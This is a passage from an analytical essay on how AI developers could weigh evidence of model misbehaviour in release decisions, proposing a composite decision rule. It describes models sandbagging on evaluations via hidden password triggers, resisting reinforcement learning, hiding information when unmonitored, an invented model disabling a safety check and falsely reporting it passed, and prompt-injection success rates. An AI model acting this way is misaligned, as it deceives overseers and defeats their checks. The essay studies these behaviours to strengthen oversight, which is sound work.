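- D is the average severity of the harm when nobody does.

Here p is the model's propensity and s is mostly its capability. N depends on how widely people use the model and what they let it access, and u depends on the safeguards.

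A pure capability threshold effectively sets p to 1. The developer estimates how much damage the model could do if it tried at every opportunity, which is close to what Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. Because p is fixed, good behavior can't lower the estimate, so the developer has to restrict access, strengthen the safeguards or limit the model's abilities.

### A better-behaved model can carry more risk

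Compare an older Model A with a newer Model B, which is ten times less inclined to attempt harm:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 1 million | 10 million |
| Chance of an attempt | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts | At most 1,000 | At most 1,000 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 20% |
| Successful attempts | At most 10 | At most 200 |
| Share stopped in time | 90% | 90% |
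| Unstopped successes | At most 1 | At most 20 |

Model B behaves better but has ten times as many opportunities, so the number of attempts stays the same. Its greater ability then makes it up to 20 times as dangerous. The growth in opportunities is realistic because people give more work to a model that is capable and seems trustworthy, so N can rise partly because p has fallen. The same arithmetic explains how Anthropic could judge Claude Mythos Preview to be both its best-aligned model and its greatest alignment-related risk.

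These figures are averages, so even for Model A, an average of one unstopped success would mean about a 63% chance of at least one, if the attempts were independent. The table also assumes that successes by either model do equal damage, which understates the risk from the more capable model.

To be no riskier than Model A, Model B would have to attempt harm at most once in 200,000 opportunities. Under the 3/n bound, a developer could support Model A's rate with 3,000 test runs with no attempts at harm, but would need 600,000 for the rate required of Model B. A developer that relies on good behavior therefore needs far more evidence of it as models become more capable.

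The capability-only method sets p to 1, so the same calculation gives 1,000 unstopped successes for Model A and 200,000 for Model B. It ranks the two correctly here but greatly exaggerates the danger of both. It would also give the same result for two equally capable models if one attempted harm every day and the other almost never did.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that measuring both capability and propensity helps predict behavior, but the gain can be small. They also predicted models' success on six existing benchmarks, none of them built to measure a propensity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions by 0.019 for benchmarks the predictor had not seen, and the gain was close to zero for those it had.

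In the formula, propensity appears only as p. In practice, it also affects how well anyone can measure s, and how large u is.

### Can the capability score be trusted?

A capability threshold assumes the worst about propensity, but applying it still depends on propensity, because the developer has to measure what the model can do and a model that sandbags makes s look smaller than it is. If Model B deliberately performed like Model A, succeeding 1% of the time, its developer would calculate at most one unstopped success when the true figure could be 20.

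*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice a model deliberately underperforming. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the input contained a hidden password. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was an indentation of two spaces instead of the usual four in the description of its tools. Two of the three honest models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

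The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was confident that Cedar, a sandbagger, was "the only model that should be deployed".

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two out of five correctly. Training was more useful than that score suggests. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that test. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but the researchers later confirmed that it would have worked.

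Training also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This is less of a problem for a capability threshold, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, not why it did worse before. A more serious limit is that the demonstration had to come from the same test. Training on other tests didn't reliably help, and neither did training the models to stop refusing, so a "helpful-only" model may still underperform quietly.

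Developers also use reinforcement learning to bring out hidden abilities, and a model can resist this by never trying the right answer. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, none is reinforced.

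Jang and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters to pick the shortest option on a multiple-choice biology test. Reinforcement learning then failed to raise its accuracy. A version that aimed for any wrong answer was less consistent, and its accuracy rose from 25% to over 50%. They also found that models have more difficulty resisting training on tests with partial credit, because different attempts earn different scores and training can reinforce the better ones.

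Another of their models wrote subtly broken code only when the program used Inspect, AISI's software for testing models. It passed about 20% of test cases with this cue and 65% without it. Reinforcement learning did not remove this behavior from the most thoroughly trained version, but about 100 steps of ordinary training on correct examples restored its performance.

Those examples came from a smaller model, which is encouraging because a developer testing the world's strongest model has no stronger one to write demonstrations. But the smaller model could already solve the tasks in question, whereas there may be no correct examples of the most dangerous tasks a frontier model might be able to do.

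Monitors did much better in this study than the blue team did in the auditing game, probably because the researchers made the sandbagging models differently. Jang and colleagues' models reasoned openly about underperforming, while Taylor and colleagues' red team tried to fool the blue team and trained its models to copy the mistakes of a real weaker model. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, monitors missed nearly all of the model's deliberate errors when it had instructions to hide them, which is closer to the auditing game's result.

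All this shows that models can sandbag and that evaluators may miss it, but the evidence that models would sandbag on their own is thinner. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, a hidden goal and a set of data-analysis questions. They added a note that the developers would treat high scores as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model never underperformed without the note, but it did so on 43% of questions with the note, and on 96% after training on invented documents that made the note more believable. Because the researchers had written the role the model was playing, these results are limited evidence of what models would do on their own.

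Jang and colleagues also tested 12 frontier models without instructing them to underperform. The models could read files about their own training and how the results would be used. A judge classed 17.9% of runs as deliberate underperformance meant to influence training when the files revealed least, and 23.3% when they revealed most. The researchers conclude that current frontier models lack a natural propensity for this behavior, mainly because many models reasoned about their situation and still answered honestly. That conclusion seems slightly too reassuring given the 17.9% rate, although the rate varied between models and the files had given them a motive.

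Anthropic monitored real use of Claude Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging and found no instances. This is some evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging, but a monitor that can't recognize sandbagging would also find none.

### Safeguards also depend on how the model behaves

For misuse, p depends on how often people try to use the model for harm and how often it complies. Refusing is a propensity, so a developer that counts refusals as a safeguard is relying on propensity even if its framework mentions only capabilities.

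The same is true of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

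Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, used a harder set chosen from its public contests. It estimated that an attacker with 15 tries per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Monitoring affects u, and a small change in the share it catches can cancel a large improvement in behavior. If monitors stop 80% of successful attempts instead of 90%, twice as many get through, which is as bad as doubling p. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks. If OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped 90% of Sol's serious misbehavior, stopping only about 79% of Astra's would cancel that improvement. OpenAI has not published the rates needed to do this calculation properly.

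The share that monitors catch also depends on the type of harm. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are obvious enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. Deliberately poor work on safety research is much harder to flag, because it looks like an honest mistake. A developer that used one average value of u would underestimate the risk from the subtlest sabotage, so it would do better to estimate u separately for each type of harm.

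### When the tendency itself becomes a hazard

A model that constantly tries to break into other systems but can't has a high p and an s near zero. Its attempts do little damage, but they are a useful warning about its successors. Once the model has enough ability and access, its inclination becomes a hazard even if every user is honest.

How much a given change in behavior matters therefore depends on the other factors. Increasing p by 1 in 10,000 would add 0.1 unstopped successes for Model A and 20 for Model B. A tendency that a developer could reasonably tolerate in the weaker model may be unacceptable in the stronger one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for this, with more evidence about propensities expected as the risk grows.

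### A patient model breaks the formula

The formula multiplies averages, which works reasonably well for a careless or overeager model because its attempts are spread across easy and hard opportunities with little planning. A strategic model could instead behave well until it found an opportunity where it was likely to succeed and nobody was watching.

To allow for this, one has to add up the opportunities separately. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model makes an attempt at opportunity i, and let xᵢ be the expected harm if it does, after taking success, safeguards and severity into account. Then:

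expected harm = Σ pᵢxᵢ = N × (p̄ × x̄ + Cov(p, x))

The bars mean averages. The simple formula leaves out the last term, the covariance, which is positive if the model is more likely to act in situations where acting does more harm.

It can easily be the largest term. Suppose that in 1,000 of Model B's 10 million opportunities, success is almost certain and no monitor is working. If the model makes an attempt at each of these and at no others, its average attempt rate is still 1 in 10,000, but it has about 1,000 unstopped successes, 50 times as many as the table predicts. Testers who sampled only ordinary opportunities would measure an attempt rate of zero.

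Haroen and colleagues showed how much an attempt rate can depend on what the model believes about oversight. They told Kimi to care only about selling gym memberships and to pursue that goal only when it was confident that nobody would read the conversation. A customer then asked whether there was anything they should know before paying. An honest answer had to mention that the company sends its renewal notice after the deadline for canceling.

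Kimi hid the problem in 3% of runs when it had no sign that monitoring was off. The rate was 11% with a notice that conversations were not being saved, and in the other runs Kimi usually held back because it suspected a trap. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that made such notices credible, and the rate with the notice rose to 90%. The rate without the notice also rose, to 14%, so the training had some side effects, but most of the change depended on the notice.

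They repeated a version of the experiment with a model that other researchers had trained to seek rewards, so that the bad tendency didn't come from the instructions. Its rate rose from 9% to 33% when it had reason to believe the notice, but stayed below 1% when it thought it was being monitored. A developer that tested only the monitored condition would have concluded the model was honest.

The researchers first tested 13 open-weight models and found none that behave this way naturally. The models mostly either declined to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved while knowing that they were in a test. The *Propensity Inference* experiments also gave little sign that strategy explains most misbehavior, and Astra's attacks in AISI's simulations were hardly patient. The simple formula is therefore probably a fair approximation for most of the misbehavior seen so far. However, it is least reliable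 for the kind of model that would be most dangerous, which a clean test record can't rule out.

### Copies of a model can fail together

Opportunities to misbehave are also not independent. A thousand copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave will probably lead the others to do so too.

Consider 1,000 copies that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting something harmful on a given day. If they act independently, they make about one attempt a day on average, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is roughly 1 in 10 million. If they all respond to the same trigger, the average is the same, but all 1,000 attempts come on one day in 1,000 and there are none on the other days. Safeguards that can handle one attempt a day may fail against a thousand at once, and many copies working together might do damage that none could do alone. Correlation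 can therefore raise u and D without changing N or p.

The Hugging Face incident, which involved hundreds of communicating agents, looked more like the second case. OpenAI has since started testing for this. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on OpenAI's honeypot exercise, the model speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of runs. Astra considered contacting other agents in under 4% of runs and arguably tried to in 0.2%.

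In another test, OpenAI presented the models with a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the large difference between the models suggests that developers can make this kind of joint failure less likely.

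One advantage of shared weights is that a developer who catches a single copy misbehaving learns something about all the copies and can restrict them together. This helps only if the first failure is small enough to survive and somebody understands what it means. OpenAI had early warnings before the Hugging Face attack but missed their significance.

### What still holds

Even a strategic model can't attempt harm more often than it has opportunities. Setting p to 1 therefore still gives an upper bound on expected harm, as long as the developer has measured the model's real abilities and allowed for copies working together. Limits on access and ability protect against a patient model as well as a careless one. Sandbagging is the main way a model's propensities can undermine the upper bound, so a developer should train the model on correct demonstrations before trusting a low capability score.

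Evidence of good behavior can justify a risk estimate below the upper limit, but only to the extent that the tests show what the model would do when it has its best opportunities to cause harm. Evidence of bad behavior is easier to use, because it shows that the model attempts harm in at least some conditions. If two models have the same abilities, access and safeguards, a developer should normally treat the one that misbehaves more as riskier. A lower rate of misbehavior is not enough to show that a newer model is safer if it is more capable, more widely used or harder to monitor.

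## What would a coherent decision rule look like?

A developer that wants to treat propensity findings consistently has to settle in advance how much a finding matters, given the model's abilities, access and safeguards. A rule for doing this is coherent if it treats similar evidence alike and never rewards the developer for knowing less. In practice, it should pass seven tests:

1. The developer writes down what each result will lead to before it sees any results.
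2. A worse finding never loosens a requirement.
3. Clean results and bad results each count for as much as they prove.
4. The requirements depend on the release stage and on what the model can reach.
5. Retraining a model triggers fresh tests.
6. A developer gains nothing by testing less.
7. A named person or body makes the decision.

Organizations in other industries ordinarily write down the consequences of a finding before they have it. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares its findings with them.

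A worse finding should never loosen a requirement, but a developer can break this principle by accident. Suppose a model tries to delete a log and gets caught every time. The developer might conclude that the model is bad at hiding and relax the monitoring. That may be true, but the developer should establish it with a capability test, which could justify the same change for a well-behaved model. Otherwise, a model that tried to delete the log ends up with less monitoring than one that left it alone.

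A rule can remove the advantage of testing less by judging each model on the highest rate of misbehavior consistent with its test results. In the earlier example, two developers' models each sabotage one task in 1,000. If the first developer sees 10 cases of sabotage in 10,000 tests, its model's 95% upper bound is about 0.17%. If the second sees none in 100, its model's bound is about 3%, so the comparison now favors the developer that tested more.

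A rule that fails these tests will sometimes lead to the wrong decision even when everyone follows it honestly. Passing them doesn't make a rule good, though, since a developer could consistently apply badly chosen limits.

### Five possible designs

Under a **report-only** rule, the developer has to publish its findings and explain its decision, but no finding obliges it to do anything else. Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this for most models. The best argument for this design is that a developer that loses nothing by reporting a bad result can describe it plainly, and can even say that the industry's overall risk is too high while going ahead with its own model. Williams and Freund consider three options Anthropic had for its old promise to pause. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape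 clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why.

The drawback is that readers see only what the developer shows them. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei conceding that in Anthropic's reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Williams and Freund also doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would provoke the public reaction that a pause would.

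**A numerical ceiling.** The developer sets a maximum rate of misbehavior and withholds any model that exceeds it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposed similar limits on risk. For example, a developer might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use its model to do a certain amount of economic damage. The paper argued that risk limits are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommended basing most decisions on capability thresholds for now, and using risk limits to help set those thresholds.

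xAI's later ceiling on lying was easier to check, but it limited a test score and not a risk. To get from one to the other, a developer can rearrange the formula for expected harm. If H is the most expected harm it will tolerate, the highest acceptable propensity is

p_max = H / (N × s × u × D),

where N, s, u and D again stand for opportunities, the chance of success, the chance that nobody intervenes in time, and severity. The ceiling has to fall as a model becomes more capable or more widely used. For the invented Models A and B, the same risk corresponded to ceilings of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200,000. A single ceiling for every model would be needlessly strict for weak models or far too loose for strong ones.

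The best argument for a ceiling is that nobody can reinterpret it the week before a launch. Outsiders can also check whether a model meets it. But a ceiling covers only behavior that someone thought to measure, and a clean score counts the same even if the model recognized the test.

**A decision rule could combine a trigger with a safety case.** Once a model reaches a certain ability or gets a certain kind of access, the developer would have to argue that it is safe enough before continuing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed this kind of argument for both development and deployment decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about these safety cases as still "nascent".

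Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues adapted the method to deceptive models in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). A developer could argue that its model is unable to scheme, that it is unable to do serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would stop it if it tried. Evidence that the model shares its developer's aims could add support. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that developers could not yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions behind these arguments. Anthropic and OpenAI now accept similar evidence, but the arguments from inability have become harder to make as models have grown stronger. GPT-6 Astra's developer has rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, so it can hardly argue that the model is too weak to do damage.

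The best reason to choose this design is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. An untested behavior leaves a gap in the safety case, but may go unnoticed under a ceiling. A safety case can also combine evidence about abilities, behavior and safeguards, which no single score can do.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) nevertheless rejects this design for now. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, considers a version in which outside auditors can halt development if they find the argument unconvincing. Westover objects that blocking dangerous deployments comes too late and ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would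 have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to approve, so companies might continue much as before, with the reviewers' approval.

A developer can partly meet the objection about timing by requiring a case before training continues, as OpenAI has suggested. The objection about weak arguments is harder to answer. If nobody can make a good case, a strict reviewer should refuse, but Westover expects real reviewers wouldn't. It would help if the developer had to list, before testing, the findings that would defeat its argument.

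Under a **committee veto**, a committee can stop a release for any reason it finds convincing. According to OpenAI (2025), its Safety and Security Committee has this power. The best argument for a veto is that a committee can respond to a warning that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the testers' unease about GPT-4o. A veto also adds caution to release decisions without giving anyone a new way to approve a release.

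However, the committee doesn't have to say in advance what would make it object, so its silence could mean that it examined the evidence or never saw it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to approve every deployment above a certain capability level. That would be stronger than an optional veto, because the developer could not proceed until the board approved.

Under **staged access with stop conditions**, the developer gives the model to a few people first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI already sets different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anthropic is experimenting with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

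The best argument for staged release is that it replaces some predictions with observations while a mistake can do only limited harm. But a model can do something irreversible at an early stage, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it published its work. A model with a long-term goal could also behave well at every stage until it had the access that goal required. And each stage adds users who would object to losing the model, so developers may be reluctant to return to an earlier stage.

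None of the five designs passes all seven tests in its basic form:

| Test | Report only | Ceiling | Trigger and safety case | Committee veto | Staged access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences written first | No | Yes | For the trigger only | No | Yes, for stop conditions |
| Worse findings never loosen requirements | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes, for stop conditions |
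| Evidence weighted by what it proves | Possible | No | Yes, if reviewers are strict | Possible | Partly |
| Access and stage count | Possible | No | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Retraining triggers fresh tests | No | Usually the same test | Only if required | Only if requested | Only if required |
| No advantage in testing less | No | Only with an upper bound | Yes, if gaps count against approval | No | Partly |
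| Named decision-maker | Possible | Not for the score itself | Needs a reviewer | Yes | Needs one at each stage |

### A composite rule

The following rule is original to this reference and combines parts of all five designs. No developer uses it, and its numbers are placeholders. It covers severe harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. A developer would still need separate safeguards against misuse and could still hold back a model because the product wasn't good enough.

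The rule depends mainly on whether the developer is relying on the model to behave well. If the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, or if tested safeguards would stop it, a bad propensity finding is a warning. If safety depends on the model choosing not to cause harm, the same finding undermines the case for releasing it.

1. **Name who decides.** An executive and an oversight committee must both agree before anyone widens access. Either can refuse for any reason. If they disagree, access stays as it is.
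2. **Register the plan.** Before testing, the developer lists the tests, the minimum number of runs, the limit for each kind of misbehavior and the consequence of exceeding it. It derives the limits from the harm it would tolerate. An outside assessor keeps a dated copy. If the developer skips a required test, the model fails it.
3. **Assign the model to a group for the access it would receive.** The developer first trains a copy on correct demonstrations, in case the model has been hiding its abilities. If two groups seem possible, it uses the stricter one.
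   - *Limited:* The model could not do severe harm with this access, even if it tried at every opportunity.
   - *Contained:* The model could do severe harm, but the safeguards would stop it. The developer shows this by instructing the model to attack them.
   - *Trusted:* The safeguards might fail, so safety depends partly on the model's good behavior. The developer needs a safety case that lists the findings that would defeat it.
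4. **Discount clean results from recognized tests.** Failures count in every run. Clean runs count only if there is no sign that the model recognized the test. If it recognized more than 10% of runs, the developer must also test it with that awareness suppressed, or in replays of real work that a separate model can't identify as tests.
5. **Act on serious findings.** A finding is serious if the model attempts sabotage, deception of its overseers or escape in a way that could contribute to severe harm. One unexplained serious finding blocks Trusted access. For Contained access, it requires new tests of the safeguards against that behavior. For Limited access, it requires disclosure and another look at the grouping. An explanation counts only if it makes a prediction and a new experiment confirms it.
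6. **Test again after retraining.** The developer needs fresh tests that the training team has not seen. The model can still fail the old test, but passing it no longer helps. The developer gets at most three rounds, with a stricter pass mark each time.
7. **Widen access one stage at a time.** Each stage has written stop conditions and a stop mechanism that someone has tried out. A serious incident sends the model back a stage until the developer has investigated.
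8. **Publish the decision.** The developer reports the results, any retraining and its reasons. If it loosens the rule, the looser version applies only to models it has not begun to test.

The rule limits retraining because a developer that keeps retraining and retesting will eventually get a pass by luck. Suppose retraining fixes nothing and a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing each fresh test. The chance of at least one pass is about 49% after three rounds and 89% after ten. To keep the total chance at 20% over three rounds, the developer would need tests that a flawed model passes only about 7% of the time.

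Discounting results from tests that a model recognizes could encourage a developer to train its models to show less awareness. The models might then learn to hide their suspicions, and their results would look better even if their behavior had not improved. The developer should therefore use more than one measure of awareness and keep those measures out of training.

### Three invented models

**Model C is weak and often deceives.** It answers questions and summarizes documents but has no tools. In 600 of 2,000 runs, its output includes a claim to have checked a source it never opened. Even after training on correct demonstrations, it can't write a working exploit.

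The developer may release Model C as a text-only assistant, because the model belongs in the Limited group, but must publish the 30% rate. A 5% ceiling on deception would have blocked the model, and a capability threshold alone would not have accounted for the lying. The developer might still hold the model back as a bad product, which would be consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback.

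The decision would change if customers wanted to connect Model C to email or payments, since the developer would then have to assess it with that access. It would also change if the developer wanted to use Model C to monitor a stronger model, because a model that lies about what it has checked makes a poor monitor even if it could do little damage by itself.

**Model D is strong and has one serious, unexplained sabotage finding.** It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. In one of 4,000 replayed coding tasks, it disabled a safety check on a new model and reported that the check had passed.

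The developer may not release Model D as an autonomous agent. Staff may keep using it, but only in closed environments, without access to training code or safety results, and only after the safeguards there pass new tests against this kind of sabotage. At the observed rate of one event in 4,000, 10 million tasks would produce 2,500 sabotaged checks. The true rate may be lower, but even the 95% lower bound implies about 130.

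A confirmed explanation could reopen the decision. Suppose the developer suspects that Model D disabled the check because a damaged file in that task appeared to tell it to. The developer predicts that the behavior will appear often with the file and never without it, then runs both versions thousands of times. If the prediction holds, Model D has a problem with misleading instructions, which the developer can fix before testing the model again. Better safeguards could also help, if they caught Model D in tests where the developer told it to sabotage the check and hide the evidence. A second unexplained case in a different setting would count against even staff use.

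**Model E is as strong as Model D and has clean results, but it often recognizes tests.** The developer set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for serious misbehavior and planned 30,000 runs, enough to support that limit if all of them were clean. Model E misbehaved in none of them, but tools for examining its internal activity show that it recognized 12,000 as tests. The other 18,000 support a limit of only about 1 in 6,000.

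The developer may use Model E internally and offer it to a small group of outside customers, with monitoring and no unsupervised access to sensitive systems. The developer may not give it a general release as an autonomous agent. Model E gets more access than Model D because it has not misbehaved, but less than it would get if it had the same record and showed little awareness.

Another 12,000 clean runs that Model E did not recognize as tests would make the sample large enough but would not settle the problem, because the model may recognize exactly those situations where misbehavior would matter most. The developer would have stronger evidence if it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and the model still stayed within the limit. If the model then began to sabotage tasks, the developer would treat it like Model D. Claude Mythos 5.2 resembles Model E in that its awareness affected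 its choices in 43% of audits. Under this rule, Anthropic would have needed to measure that effect before giving the model any access that depended on good behavior.

### Is the evidence good enough for a rule?

One could object that propensity measurement is too immature for written limits. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk and note that most AI-specific risk standards were written for narrower systems. A precise limit could make a bad test seem more reliable than it is, and any number chosen today will probably look arbitrary in a few years.

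Developers release models whether or not the science is ready, so they already make these decisions with poor evidence. Under the composite rule, a model gets less access if its tests are weak, because clean results from weak tests prove less. That seems the right way to handle an immature science. But weak evidence doesn't justify treating every strange failure as proof of a hidden plan, so the rule lets a developer test an innocent explanation.

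The rule will still produce false alarms. In the earlier example with 10,000 models, 95 of the 145 that failed were not strategically deceptive. If P is the chance that a failure is a real warning, L is the loss that holding the model would prevent, and C is the cost of the delay, holding it is worthwhile when

P × L > C.

With P at about 34%, a delay is justified only if the loss it would prevent is at least roughly three times the harm it would cause. A few weeks' delay will easily meet that condition for a model that could shut down a hospital, but it might not for Model C. A false alarm about deception may also reveal a real fault, since something caused the model to fail.

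Holding a model back can hurt people who would have used it well. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this cost for open-weight models, where the worry is misuse. Withholding delays only people who can't get a comparable model elsewhere, so it may delay defenders more than well-funded attackers. Giving selected defenders early access provides a head start only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and early access lasts τ years, the chance of this is

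μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's baseline, attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average and early access lasts three months (both invented figures), defenders have about a 57% chance of finishing before early access ends and before attackers find a substitute. A release stage therefore has to last long enough for defenders to make good use of it.

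This argument is weaker when the danger is the model's own behavior. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model that behaves well, customers lose little while the developer withholds its own. Releasing the badly behaved model would add harm that the competitor's model does not cause.

### Why not rely on judgment?

OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is a good argument for relying on judgment rather than written rules. No published limit required the decision, and a rule written a year earlier might not have covered the model's mixture of dishonesty and overreach. People also tend to do only the minimum that written rules require.

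The composite rule leaves plenty of room for judgment, mostly to refuse access. The executive and the committee can refuse it for reasons nobody wrote down, but they can approve it only if the model meets the registered conditions. This asymmetry is deliberate, because commercial pressure mostly pushes toward release. Somebody still has to judge whether a finding is serious and whether an experiment confirms an explanation.

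The same disagreement has come up over government powers. Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases, training and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. Lifland is probably right, but a process can at least require officials to say what evidence they used and what would change their minds.

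### Would a careful developer fall behind?

A developer could adopt much of the composite rule alone without much burden. Registering a test plan, reporting upper bounds and practicing an emergency stop take some staff time but don't delay a launch by months. Fresh tests are more expensive. The main competitive disadvantage comes when the rule requires a developer to hold back a finished model and its competitors have no such rule.

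Developers sometimes accept sacrifices of this kind. According to Lotz, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He argues that careful practices can also spread through competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. As an executive at Anthropic, he has an obvious interest in this theory, but it is a plausible account of how practices that require little sacrifice spread. Competition for recruits seems less likely to persuade a company to give up a finished model.

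A delay that is expensive for one company may do little to slow the field. Lifland reports a model in which the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Using the 14-day waiting period throughout the rapid phase of AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest developers should choose the kind of delay carefully.

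OpenAI wants competitors to face the same limits. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for public standards on when to stop a training run and when a model is safe to release. More recently, OpenAI said that technical work inside individual companies would not be enough and that standards should cover when to slow or stop development. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Pachocki's position in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if it has to, but enforcing formal safety standards requires wider action, including international coordination.

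Pachocki made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), which is that developers compare their models' progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average, over all tokens in a text, of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, a model gives the right token a typical probability of about 50%.

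Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's alignment audits to become less reliable and models to recognize tests more often. He therefore proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning.

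Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal with two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in full in a commentary with the same title.

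*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and add that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is harsh, but it will be hard to refute until OpenAI names a limit.

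Perplexity per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 1,050, but one divides it into 1,500 tokens and the other into 1,750. Their log-perplexities are then 0.70 and 0.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference if both companies used the same text, but they would still have to agree on that text and keep it out of their training data.

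The proposal has the same basic form as a capability trigger followed by a safety case, so Westover's criticisms apply. Westover and Lifland's group sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies can use for AI research. This limit wouldn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe, but it would also restrict work on well-behaved models.

Monitorability is a sensible place to start, because developers need it to trust most other evidence about a model's behavior. If overseers can't tell what a model is doing, low rates of observed misbehavior are weak evidence that it behaves well. Perplexity could show when to look more closely, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that judging whether a model is monitorable enough is a separate matter.

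A monitorability threshold would not settle a case like Model D, because overseers might see exactly what the model did and still be unable to explain it. Developers would also have to agree to hold back a sufficiently capable model after a single unexplained act of sabotage, and to let someone outside the company check that they do.
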